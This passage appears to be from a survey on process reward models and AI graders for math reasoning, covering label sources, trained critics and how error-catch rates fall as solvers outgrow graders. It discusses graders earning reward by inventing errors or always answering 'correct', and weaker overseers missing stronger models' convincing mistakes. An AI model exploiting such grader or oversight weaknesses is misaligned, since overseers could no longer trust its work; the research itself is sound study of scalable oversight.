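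Two reward models from the company Skywork needed a threshold, so Zheng and colleagues chose the one with the best F1 on grade-school problems and used it for all of *ProcessBench*. A separate threshold for the MATH problems would have helped only marginally, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the models' low scores on those problems.

False alarms add up over a long solution, whatever the threshold. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, it accepts 0.95⁹ = 63% of correct nine-step solutions and only 13% of correct forty-step solutions. Late errors are also harder to locate, because the grader must first pass every step before them.

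Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, on PRM800K and got an average F1 of 56.5 on *ProcessBench*. On hard problems, the trained model mainly failed to locate errors in flawed solutions. It found the first error in 53% of flawed solutions on the easiest subset (GSM8K) but only 30% on the hardest (Omni-MATH), while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell only from 95% to 86%.

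Results also depend on how training treats neutral labels. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* trained the same model on the same dataset but kept all three labels as numerical scores, which raised the average F1 to 60.6. On Omni-MATH, the location rate rose from 30% to 50%, while the acceptance rate fell from 86% to 57%. Much of the change therefore looks like greater strictness, which a higher threshold might also have produced.

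### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with a procedure that needs only the final answer to each problem. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it N times. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8.

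This example uses invented counts to show how the method might label math-22, where the right answer is 152 and the first error is in step 2.

| Cut after | Continuations that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 (first error) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

One continuation from step 2 identifies the sign mismatch between cos 208°, which is negative, and cos(−28°), which is positive, then goes back and finds 152. The hard labels therefore put the first error at step 3, one step late. The label for step 2 correctly records that a solver could still recover from that point, not whether the step is true. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as the difference between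 a reward model, which judges the current step, and a value model, which predicts future success.

The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If the completer has a chance p of reaching the right answer after a sound step, all eight continuations fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. That probability is 0.4% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5%. A weak completer will therefore label most sound steps as wrong on problems it can rarely solve. As a result, the same step can get different labels from different completers.

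Sampling more continuations makes correct steps less likely to be marked wrong, but wrong steps more likely to be marked correct. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one succeeds 34% of the time with N = 4, 57% with N = 8 and 81% with N = 16. *Math-Shepherd* compared its labels with hand labels for 160 steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with N = 4 and less accurate with more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps passed.

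Requiring more than one success does not seem to fix this, since Zhang and colleagues found that graders got steadily worse as the required number rose. A likely reason is that a stricter rule rejects more sound steps on hard problems.

In the *Math-Shepherd* tests, larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not trained on the test questions gave much worse ones. The method therefore works best on problems the completer already knows, which seriously limits its use for checking work on new problems.

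A third source of noise is that a continuation can reach the right answer by luck, through bad reasoning, and the method still counts it as evidence that the step was sound. About half of the Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer in *ProcessBench* have flawed reasoning, so this must happen often on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning. A 7B model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the same model trained on PRM800K.

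Some of these graders seem to have learned to judge the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that several published reward models, including the original *Math-Shepherd* grader, gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

### What the label source does to the grader

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on four sets of labels and tested the resulting graders on *ProcessBench*. Two sets used continuations. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produced the third by reading each solution and judging its steps. The fourth was PRM800K. The F1 scores use the location rate.

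| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH acceptance | Omni-MATH location | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 54.4% | 12.1% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 95.4% | 22.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 86.3% | 29.8% | 56.5 |

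Human labels gave the best average with the least data. They also generalized best to olympiad problems, although they cover only MATH. The new continuation labels did best on grade-school arithmetic, where a completer almost always succeeds after a sound step and the label is close to a real test of correctness. On Omni-MATH, the grader trained on these labels had an F1 of 19.8, not far above the roughly 13 that blind guessing could get on solutions of this length. It also rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, as one would expect if its training data marked many sound steps on hard problems as wrong.

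The order reverses when the task is to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer. The new continuation labels gave the best average accuracy (65.9%) and human labels nearly the worst (64.9%). The gaps are small, though, and a plain majority vote beat them all (66.2%). As on *PRMBench*, picking good answers was a different skill from finding errors, which may be why developers who tested their reward models only on answer selection didn't notice the problem.

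### Checking labels against a second source

Zhang and colleagues' fix was to combine two of these sources, keeping a solution for training only if the continuation labels and the judging model's labels put the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The resulting grader did much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

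The filter works because the two sources tend to make different mistakes. Labels from continuations are wrong when a problem is too hard for the completer or a mistake is easy to undo, while the judge's labels are wrong when it misreads a step. The two will therefore seldom pick the same wrong step by accident. But both can accept a flawed solution if the judge overlooks the error and a continuation corrects it or reaches the right answer by luck. The filter also discards cases where the two sources disagree, which probably include many of the subtle errors that a grader most needs to learn.

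The team's released graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72B version, were trained with this filter and score 73.5 and 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, the 7B version located 56.0% of the errors. The filter alone can't explain the 7B version's 73.5, because with 860,000 samples, training with the filter only matched training on the judge's labels, which scored 46.5. More data is one likely reason for the higher score, since the team ran later experiments on three million samples and the filter kept about half of them.

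Another approach is to generate reasoning whose correctness a program can determine. The researchers behind *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* used planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where each move is a reasoning step. An exact planner scores every move on a five-level scale:

- 0 for a move that the rules forbid
- 0.25 for one that makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 for one that the best plan would have to undo
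- 0.75 for a valid move that is not optimal
- 1 for an optimal move

This produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems, without human labellers or sampled continuations.

Adding these steps to other training data raised F1 on *ProcessBench* by 13.4% on average, but the gains varied widely. A grader trained on *Math-Shepherd* data improved from 30.4 to 44.0, one trained on PRM800K from 60.6 to 62.9, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B only from 73.5 to 73.6. The puzzles seem to help most when the original labels are poor. The lowest of the scale's five levels marks a step as invalid, and the other four measure how much a valid move helps. The scores therefore also mix correctness with the prospect of success, although the planner computes that prospect exactly.

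Two other projects label the validity of each step more directly. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and the label depends only on whether the step is valid given the steps before it. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates ordinary mathematical solutions into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and marks a step as wrong if Lean rejects its translation.

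The weak point of the Lean method is the translation. In one *LeanPRM* example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version refers to the library theorem in a form Lean doesn't accept, so the step gets the label "theorem misapplication" although the mathematics is sound.

Formal labels can also make a grader stricter than a benchmark's own labels. Across three development checkpoints, a 4-billion-parameter *LeanPRM* grader flagged a step before the official first error in 158, then 236, then 379 *ProcessBench* solutions. The researchers think this is because their labels mark the first unjustified step, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. They have not checked the early flags, so some could simply be false alarms.

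### Critics that reason before they judge

Critics take the same input as process reward models, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) summarizes the critics' procedure as "think" and then "judge". *ScalePRM* (2025) includes one grader that outputs only step verdicts and another that writes a rationale before each verdict.

The simplest critic is a general model prompted to check a solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that such critics often fail to reach a verdict. On the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench*, 51% of the outputs from a 1.5B reasoning model and 13% of those from a 14B model were unusable. Some critics tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, while others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Small changes to the prompt's wording could also shift the F1 score by three or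 four points.

A small amount of training fixed most of this. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 fairly short critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. Training the 14B model on these took an hour and a half on one GPU. Its share of unusable outputs fell to 2%, and its F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 72.8 to 87.3. These F1 scores appear to measure verdicts on whole solutions, so they are not comparable with the first-error scores in this section.

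Requiring a match on every step improved the grader. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept every critique with the right overall verdict, they had almost twice as much training data but a substantially worse grader. A critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a flawed solution because of a correct step. A filter based only on the verdict keeps such critiques, and the model learns to imitate them.

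The trained critic, ThinkPRM, still has weaknesses. Once it has called a step wrong, it becomes more likely to call later steps wrong too. This doesn't matter if only the first flagged step counts, but it makes the later verdicts less useful. Its confidence scores also cluster near 0 and 1, so changing the threshold does little to change how strict it is. It also takes more compute to run than a reward model that generates no text.

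ThinkPRM and GenPRM, a similar critic, learn from a fixed collection of filtered critiques. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training soon stops helping, and uses reinforcement learning instead. Its critic writes its own analysis of a step, gives a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not.

*StepWiser*'s labels come from continuations, but one version compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it. In the math-22 example, the rate drops from 6 in 8 to 1 in 8 at step 2, a ratio of 0.17. Any cutoff between 0.17 and 1 would mark step 1 as right and step 2 as wrong, whereas *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels put the first error at step 3. Comparing rates corrects the late label here, but the labels are still affected by lucky answers and still depend on the completer.

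Xiong and colleagues also had to stop the critic from calling every step correct. With their 1.5B solver, the hard-label rule labeled 70.2% of the steps "correct", so a critic that always said "correct" would have earned 70.2% of the possible reward. They discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were the same size, which reduced that figure to 50%. Without this balancing, some of their early critics learned to give the same answer almost every time.

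### How to reward only real errors

A critic rewarded for the right verdict can earn that reward even when its reasons are wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a proof grader at DeepSeek. The grader reads a problem, a proof and a marking guide, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale but had not marked where the errors were.

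At first, the reward depended only on the format of the answer and the distance between the grader's score s′ and the expert's score s:

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose an expert gave a proof a score of 0 because of a false claim in its fifth step. A grader that also gave a score of 0 would earn the full reward of 1, whether it found the false claim or missed it and reported an imaginary error in the second step. This formula doesn't penalize inventing errors in a flawed proof.

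The solution was to grade the grader's reports. Experts rated a set of reports on whether the faults in them existed and justified the score, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. Its rating then became a third factor:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors multiply, a grader that invents an error and gets R_meta = 0 now receives no reward, even if its score is right. In the example, declaring the proof perfect also gives a reward of 0, because R_score is 0, so the grader gains nothing by inventing an error instead. It can get the full reward only by matching the expert's score and giving reasons that the meta-verifier accepts.

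After this change, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems because the meta-verifier both supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so a grader that had learned to write convincing but false reports would also have scored higher. The method depends on the meta-verifier being hard to fool, which is plausible because confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. But the formula does not reward naming the earliest error, so a grader can earn full marks by reporting a real error later in the proof.

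The team later used the same idea to label new proofs automatically. The grader examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times and decides by majority whether to confirm it. If the meta-verifier confirms enough reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof counts as correct. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the team says its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

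As with the pooled flags on *Hard2Verify*, repeated checks help only with errors that the grader sometimes detects. If it never detects a certain kind of error, the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct, and training on that label would reinforce the failure to detect it. Occasional expert checks are therefore still useful, especially on proofs the system has passed.

### Can a small trained grader beat a larger untrained one?

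The first-error scores on *ProcessBench* allow a fairly clean comparison of models within Alibaba's Qwen family. "Prompted" in this table means the model had no special training as a grader.

| Grader | Parameters | Method | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7B | prompted | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | prompted | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Reward model, new continuation labels | 7B | trained | 19.8 | 40.1 |
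| Reward model, human labels | 7B | trained | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7B | trained, filtered labels | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32B | prompted | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 32B | prompted, long reasoning | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72B | prompted | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 72B | trained, filtered labels | 71.1 | 78.3 |

All the trained 7B graders started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 19.9 on this benchmark as a prompted critic. The best training raised the score to 73.5, above GPT-4o (61.9) but below o1-mini (87.9). The trained grader also beat a prompted model ten times its size (61.2), which had served as a judge to help filter the training labels.

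The comparison favors the trained grader in one respect. Zhang and colleagues took some of its training solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which also generated about 23% of the solutions in *ProcessBench*. The grader was therefore trained on many examples of these models' typical mistakes.

Long reasoning also helped a lot, though less than the best training did. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 22 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size, although neither was specially trained as a grader. On the MATH problems, QwQ's location rate was higher (78% compared with 37%), but its acceptance rate was lower (79% compared with 96%).

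Khalifa and colleagues compared a trained critic, ThinkPRM, with a trained reward model built from the same 14B model. ThinkPRM trained on about 8,000 step labels and the reward model on 712,000, yet ThinkPRM scored up to eight points higher on *ProcessBench*. Its lead grew to 15 points on 200 Omni-MATH problems, where the researchers made it recheck its work. These scores again appear to measure judgments of whole solutions, so they don't show which kind of model is better at finding the exact wrong step.

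On harder material, reasoning seems to matter more than training as a grader. On the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-20B, a much smaller reasoning model that was only prompted to grade, had a higher first-error F1 than the trained grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (45.3 vs. 37.3). The gpt-oss model is also newer, so the difference may not be due to method alone.

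## How accuracy changes as the solver outgrows the grader

Most of the comparisons so far changed the grader and kept the solutions fixed. For an overseer, solvers keep improving while the available grader may not. The capability gap is the solver's accuracy minus the grader's when both solve the same problems. If the solver gets 80% right and the grader would get 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

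The share of errors a grader catches depends on the solver's ability, the grader's ability and the difficulty of the problems. These effects are hard to separate because strong solvers make most of their mistakes on hard problems. Suppose a grader catches 70% of errors on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, regardless of which solver made them. If a weak solver makes 60% of its errors on easy problems, the grader catches 54% of all its errors. If a strong solver makes 10% of its errors on easy problems, the grader catches 34%. The catch rate falls by 20 points, even though the strong solver's errors are no harder to spot on problems of equal difficulty.

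### Fifteen models in both roles

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues varied the three factors separately. They had 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o each grade solutions from all 15 models. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. They measured a model's ability as the share of its 64 attempts per problem that reached the right answer. A problem's difficulty score is that share averaged over the solvers, so a high score means an easy problem. Graders judged only whether a solution was correct, and a solution counted as flawed if its final answer was wrong.

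To compare solvers on equal terms, the researchers kept only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and used one wrong solution per solver for each problem. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver despite having fewer parameters. Graders also accepted most correct solutions from any solver and nearly all of those from the strongest, so they approved almost all of the strong solvers' work.

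The catch rate fell in this way for nearly all graders and in all three subject areas. It also fell with a 235-billion-parameter grader, and when the prompt included instructions to solve the problem first or to check step by step. The catch rates of two graders that reason at length before answering also fell, though apparently by less.

On one problem from the study, Qwen2.5-72B caught Llama-3.1-8B's error but missed GPT-4o's. Two people each pick a random number from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. It is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then also counted the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o wrote early on that both numbers must be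 odd, forgetting that both could be 2, and correctly derived 25/36 from this false claim. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the claim in its review and accepted the solution. It had already solved the problem when reviewing Llama-3.1-8B's solution, so a lack of ability to solve it doesn't explain the miss.

A grader can spot Llama's mistake from the text alone, because two of the steps contradict each other. In GPT-4o's solution, every step after the first error is consistent with it, so a grader has to question the wrong claim itself. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. The better the solver, the fewer of its wrong solutions contained any of these flaws.

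Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the drop. If the key is wrong, every correct solution is marked as containing an error, so the problem almost always passes the researchers' filter. Strong solvers get such problems right more often, and a grader that accepts their solutions appears to have missed an error. A fall of 51 points is probably too large for faulty keys to be the main cause.

### What difficulty and grader ability change

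As problems got harder, graders accepted fewer correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend. This seems to be because graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Two of the six balls in Bob's bag would restore the match, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o, as grader, got 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of its wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

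Comparing answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the grader always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the incorrect ones, because the solver's wrong answer matches the grader's half the time. Its balanced accuracy (here the average of the acceptance and catch rates) is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on their hardest text-reasoning problems.

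Unlike the other graders, the reasoning graders caught more errors as problems got easier. So when a reasoning grader's catch rate falls on a strong solver's work, harder problems may explain some of the drop, as in the invented example above. That explanation has little support for the other graders.

A grader's ability to solve the problems mattered most at medium difficulty, where its correlation with balanced accuracy was above 0.9. The gain was steady but small. A model that solved about half of these problems had a balanced accuracy near 0.70, and one that solved about 80% reached 0.75. On hard problems, extra ability stopped helping early. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one hard set and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

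The gap between solver and grader can't predict accuracy by itself. All graders judged the same solvers. On the hard set, Qwen2.5-72B was as accurate as Qwen3-32B even though its gap was 20 points wider. On the easiest set, two graders with almost the same gap differed in accuracy.

A better grader also helps less when the solver is strong. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a grader shrank as solvers improved, because both caught fewer errors. On text reasoning by the strongest solver tested, both caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

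### How much lower is the location rate?

Zhou and colleagues did not ask graders where the errors were, but a grader can't locate an error in a solution it accepts as correct. So if Qwen2.5-72B rejects 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, it can locate the first error in at most 17% of them. This limit strictly applies only to the same run, since a prompt that asks for a step number may make the grader more likely to reject solutions. The study also leaves out solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a grader that compares answers would be especially likely to accept.

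*Hard2Verify* gives an idea of how far the location rate can fall below this limit. With its step-by-step prompt, the same step labels determine both whether a grader rejected a proof and which step it flagged first. The counts below are calculated from the rates Pandit and colleagues published for that prompt.

| Grader | Flawed proofs rejected (of 158) | First error located | Share of rejections at the right step |
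|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 122 | 67 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 27 | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 9 | 18% |

Weaker graders reject fewer flawed proofs, and when they reject one, they are less likely to flag the right step first. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the right step first in 9 of its 50 rejections, and picking a step at random would have succeeded in five or six. The catch rate therefore overstates graders' ability to locate errors, especially for the weakest graders. If the same is true when the solver improves and the grader stays the same, the location rate will fall faster than the catch rate. The table can't confirm this, because it compares different graders on the same proofs.

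Qwen2.5-72B's 18% also doesn't apply to the results of Zhou and colleagues. Their problems are mostly easier than olympiad proofs, and on *ProcessBench* the same model had an average F1 of 61.2, which requires a location rate of at least 44%.

### Can a model check proofs it couldn't write?

Pandit and colleagues also broke down their results by solver for three models that had both written and graded the proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching Claude's wrong steps. Claude was the weakest solver, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. As a grader, it accepted almost every step and largely failed to find the stronger models' errors.

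This agrees with the trend that Zhou and colleagues found, but the order of the strongest solvers does not. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct proofs than Gemini, yet as graders, both models had their lowest catch rates on Gemini's steps. Something besides solver ability evidently makes errors hard to catch. The solvers also made errors on different problems. Claude failed on nearly everything, including the easier problems, while GPT-5's failures were presumably concentrated on the harder ones.

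Claude's failure is consistent with the earlier finding that all three models graded their own steps more accurately than they had written them. Pandit and colleagues infer from that finding that graders may not need to be as capable as the best solvers, but a model's grading accuracy exceeds its solving accuracy whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude wrote slightly more than half of its steps correctly, and over the whole benchmark it accepted 97.5% of correct steps and flagged 43.7% of wrong ones. If exactly half of its own steps were correct, its grading accuracy at these rates would be 71%, even though it would miss more than half of the wrong steps. Flagging just over 2.5% of the wrong steps would be enough to raise its grading accuracy above 50%.

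A more basic problem with the inference is that a model checking its own work is as capable as the solver, so the result is not evidence about weaker graders.

Other results from *Hard2Verify* support the inference better. The small open model gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the flawed proofs and accepted 38 of the 42 correct ones, so a grader apparently needn't be as large as the models it checks. But it located the first error in only 42% of the flawed proofs, compared with 68% for GPT-5. Pandit and colleagues did not report how many of the 80 problems each grader could solve, and they note that the ranking of graders roughly follows mathematical ability. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a smaller model can give useful verdicts on frontier proofs, but much weaker evidence that a less capable model can find the exact step where a proof first goes wrong.

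### Models that make the same mistakes

A grader may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, which included Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. They measured how much a grader helps when a solver keeps trying until the grader accepts a solution:

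Gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the solver is right with probability p, and the grader has acceptance rate A and catch rate C, then

precision = pA / (pA + (1 − p)(1 − C)).

If a solver is right half the time and its grader has A = 90% and C = 68%, precision is 74%, a gain of 24 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time and the grader has A = 95% and C = 17%, precision is 91%, a gain of about one point. Even with a catch rate of 68%, the gain for this stronger solver would be only six points, because the most it could gain is ten. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that the grader has become worse at finding errors.

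Zhou and colleagues found a benefit when GPT-4o filtered the solutions of weaker models. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models graded themselves, somewhat larger when they graded other models in their family, and largest when they graded other families. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern in two generations of Qwen models. The researchers also compared numerical representations of the solver's and grader's solutions. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong ones the grader accepted.

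Self-checking may also explain the small gains. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A solver that has already checked its work has removed the errors it can recognize, so a second check by the same model finds few others.

The advantage of grading other families may also partly reflect solver ability. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were among the best solvers in the study, so the other families they graded were mostly weaker models. Weaker solvers make errors that are easier to catch and have more room for improvement.

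In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, and it tended to be higher for smaller judges.

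Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Its simplest version is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. They must then both be wrong on 12% of questions, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%. A grader that solves the problem and compares answers would have little chance of catching these shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues extended the formula to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

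With this measure, they compared 130 models with other developers' models of similar accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. An overseer who switches to a stronger grader may therefore lose some of the benefit, because that grader is more likely to share the solver's mistakes. But the comparison covers multiple-choice questions and models of about equal ability, so it doesn't show how often a strong solver and a much weaker grader fail on the same question.

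The fall from 68% to 17% may also partly reflect similarity between the grader and the strong solver. Both were Qwen models, while the weak solver was a Llama model, so the strong solver was both more capable and more closely related to the grader. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because graders from other families showed the same trend.

### Do stronger solvers write more convincing mistakes?

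In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined whether a solver's written reasoning helps a reader judge its answer. The readers were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one test, they saw only the question and the answer and could reason briefly before judging. In another, they also saw the solver's reasoning but had to judge immediately.

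The researchers' main score is the average of the readers' accuracy on four equally weighted groups, divided by whether the answer was right and whether the reader had judged the bare answer correctly. The table shows the catch rates for the two groups of wrong answers as percentages.

| Solver | GSM8K accuracy | Catch rate if reader had accepted bare answer | Catch rate if reader had rejected it | MATH500 accuracy | Catch rate if reader had accepted bare answer | Catch rate if reader had rejected it |
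|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4 | 46.9 | 72.3 | 32.9 | 71.0 | 90.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9 | 59.5 | 76.4 | 46.5 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 78.7 | 51.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9 | 7.3 | 26.3 | 98.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8 | 15.7 | 35.5 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |

The most accurate solvers' wrong answers were usually among the hardest to catch. When readers had rejected a wrong GSM8K answer from DeepSeek-V3 without seeing its reasoning, they rejected it again only 26% of the time after seeing the reasoning. Some of these reversals may have happened because the readers had no room to reason in the second test, but they had the same restriction for every solver, so it can't explain the differences between solvers. Llama4-Maverick was an exception on MATH500, where it was 90% accurate but readers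 caught about four out of five of its errors.

The figures for the best solvers are uncertain. Each benchmark contributed only 200 questions, so a solver with 98% accuracy probably erred on only a handful of them. Those questions may be unusually hard, or their answer keys may be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also compared successive training stages of the same model, Tulu3.1-8B. Preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that raters prefer, raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 66% to 82%. Of the wrong answers that readers had accepted without seeing the reasoning, the share they caught after seeing it fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing removed cues to the errors. Alternatively, the model may have stopped making mistakes that were easy to catch, leaving mostly hard ones.

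Seeing the reasoning didn't help people much either. In a small study with 19 students and 40 problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning.

One remedy is "reflect-and-rephrase", in which a model compares a solution with other responses to the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the reasoning with doubts marked at the relevant steps. The final answer stays the same. This raised the main score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.02 to 0.08 for three solvers with 7 or 8 billion parameters on both mathematics benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from wrong answers. Changing only the style did not work reliably. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text all lowered the score on GSM8K.

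The method did not consistently help on factual questions. For these, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and another model add its objections to the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. This approach relies on a checker that knows more than the solver, so it is of little use to an overseer whose best grader is weaker than the solver. Comparing several responses doesn't need a stronger model, but it can only reveal mistakes that the solver doesn't make every time. Zhu and colleagues did not test either method on the strongest solvers, whose errors were the hardest to catch.

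### Curves of oversight against the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted curves that predict when a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They used four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent, including a debate before a judge and a search for hidden malicious code. Each model has a rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

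P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which does not necessarily rise at the same rate as general ability. In the fitted curves, game skill is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability once it can play, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

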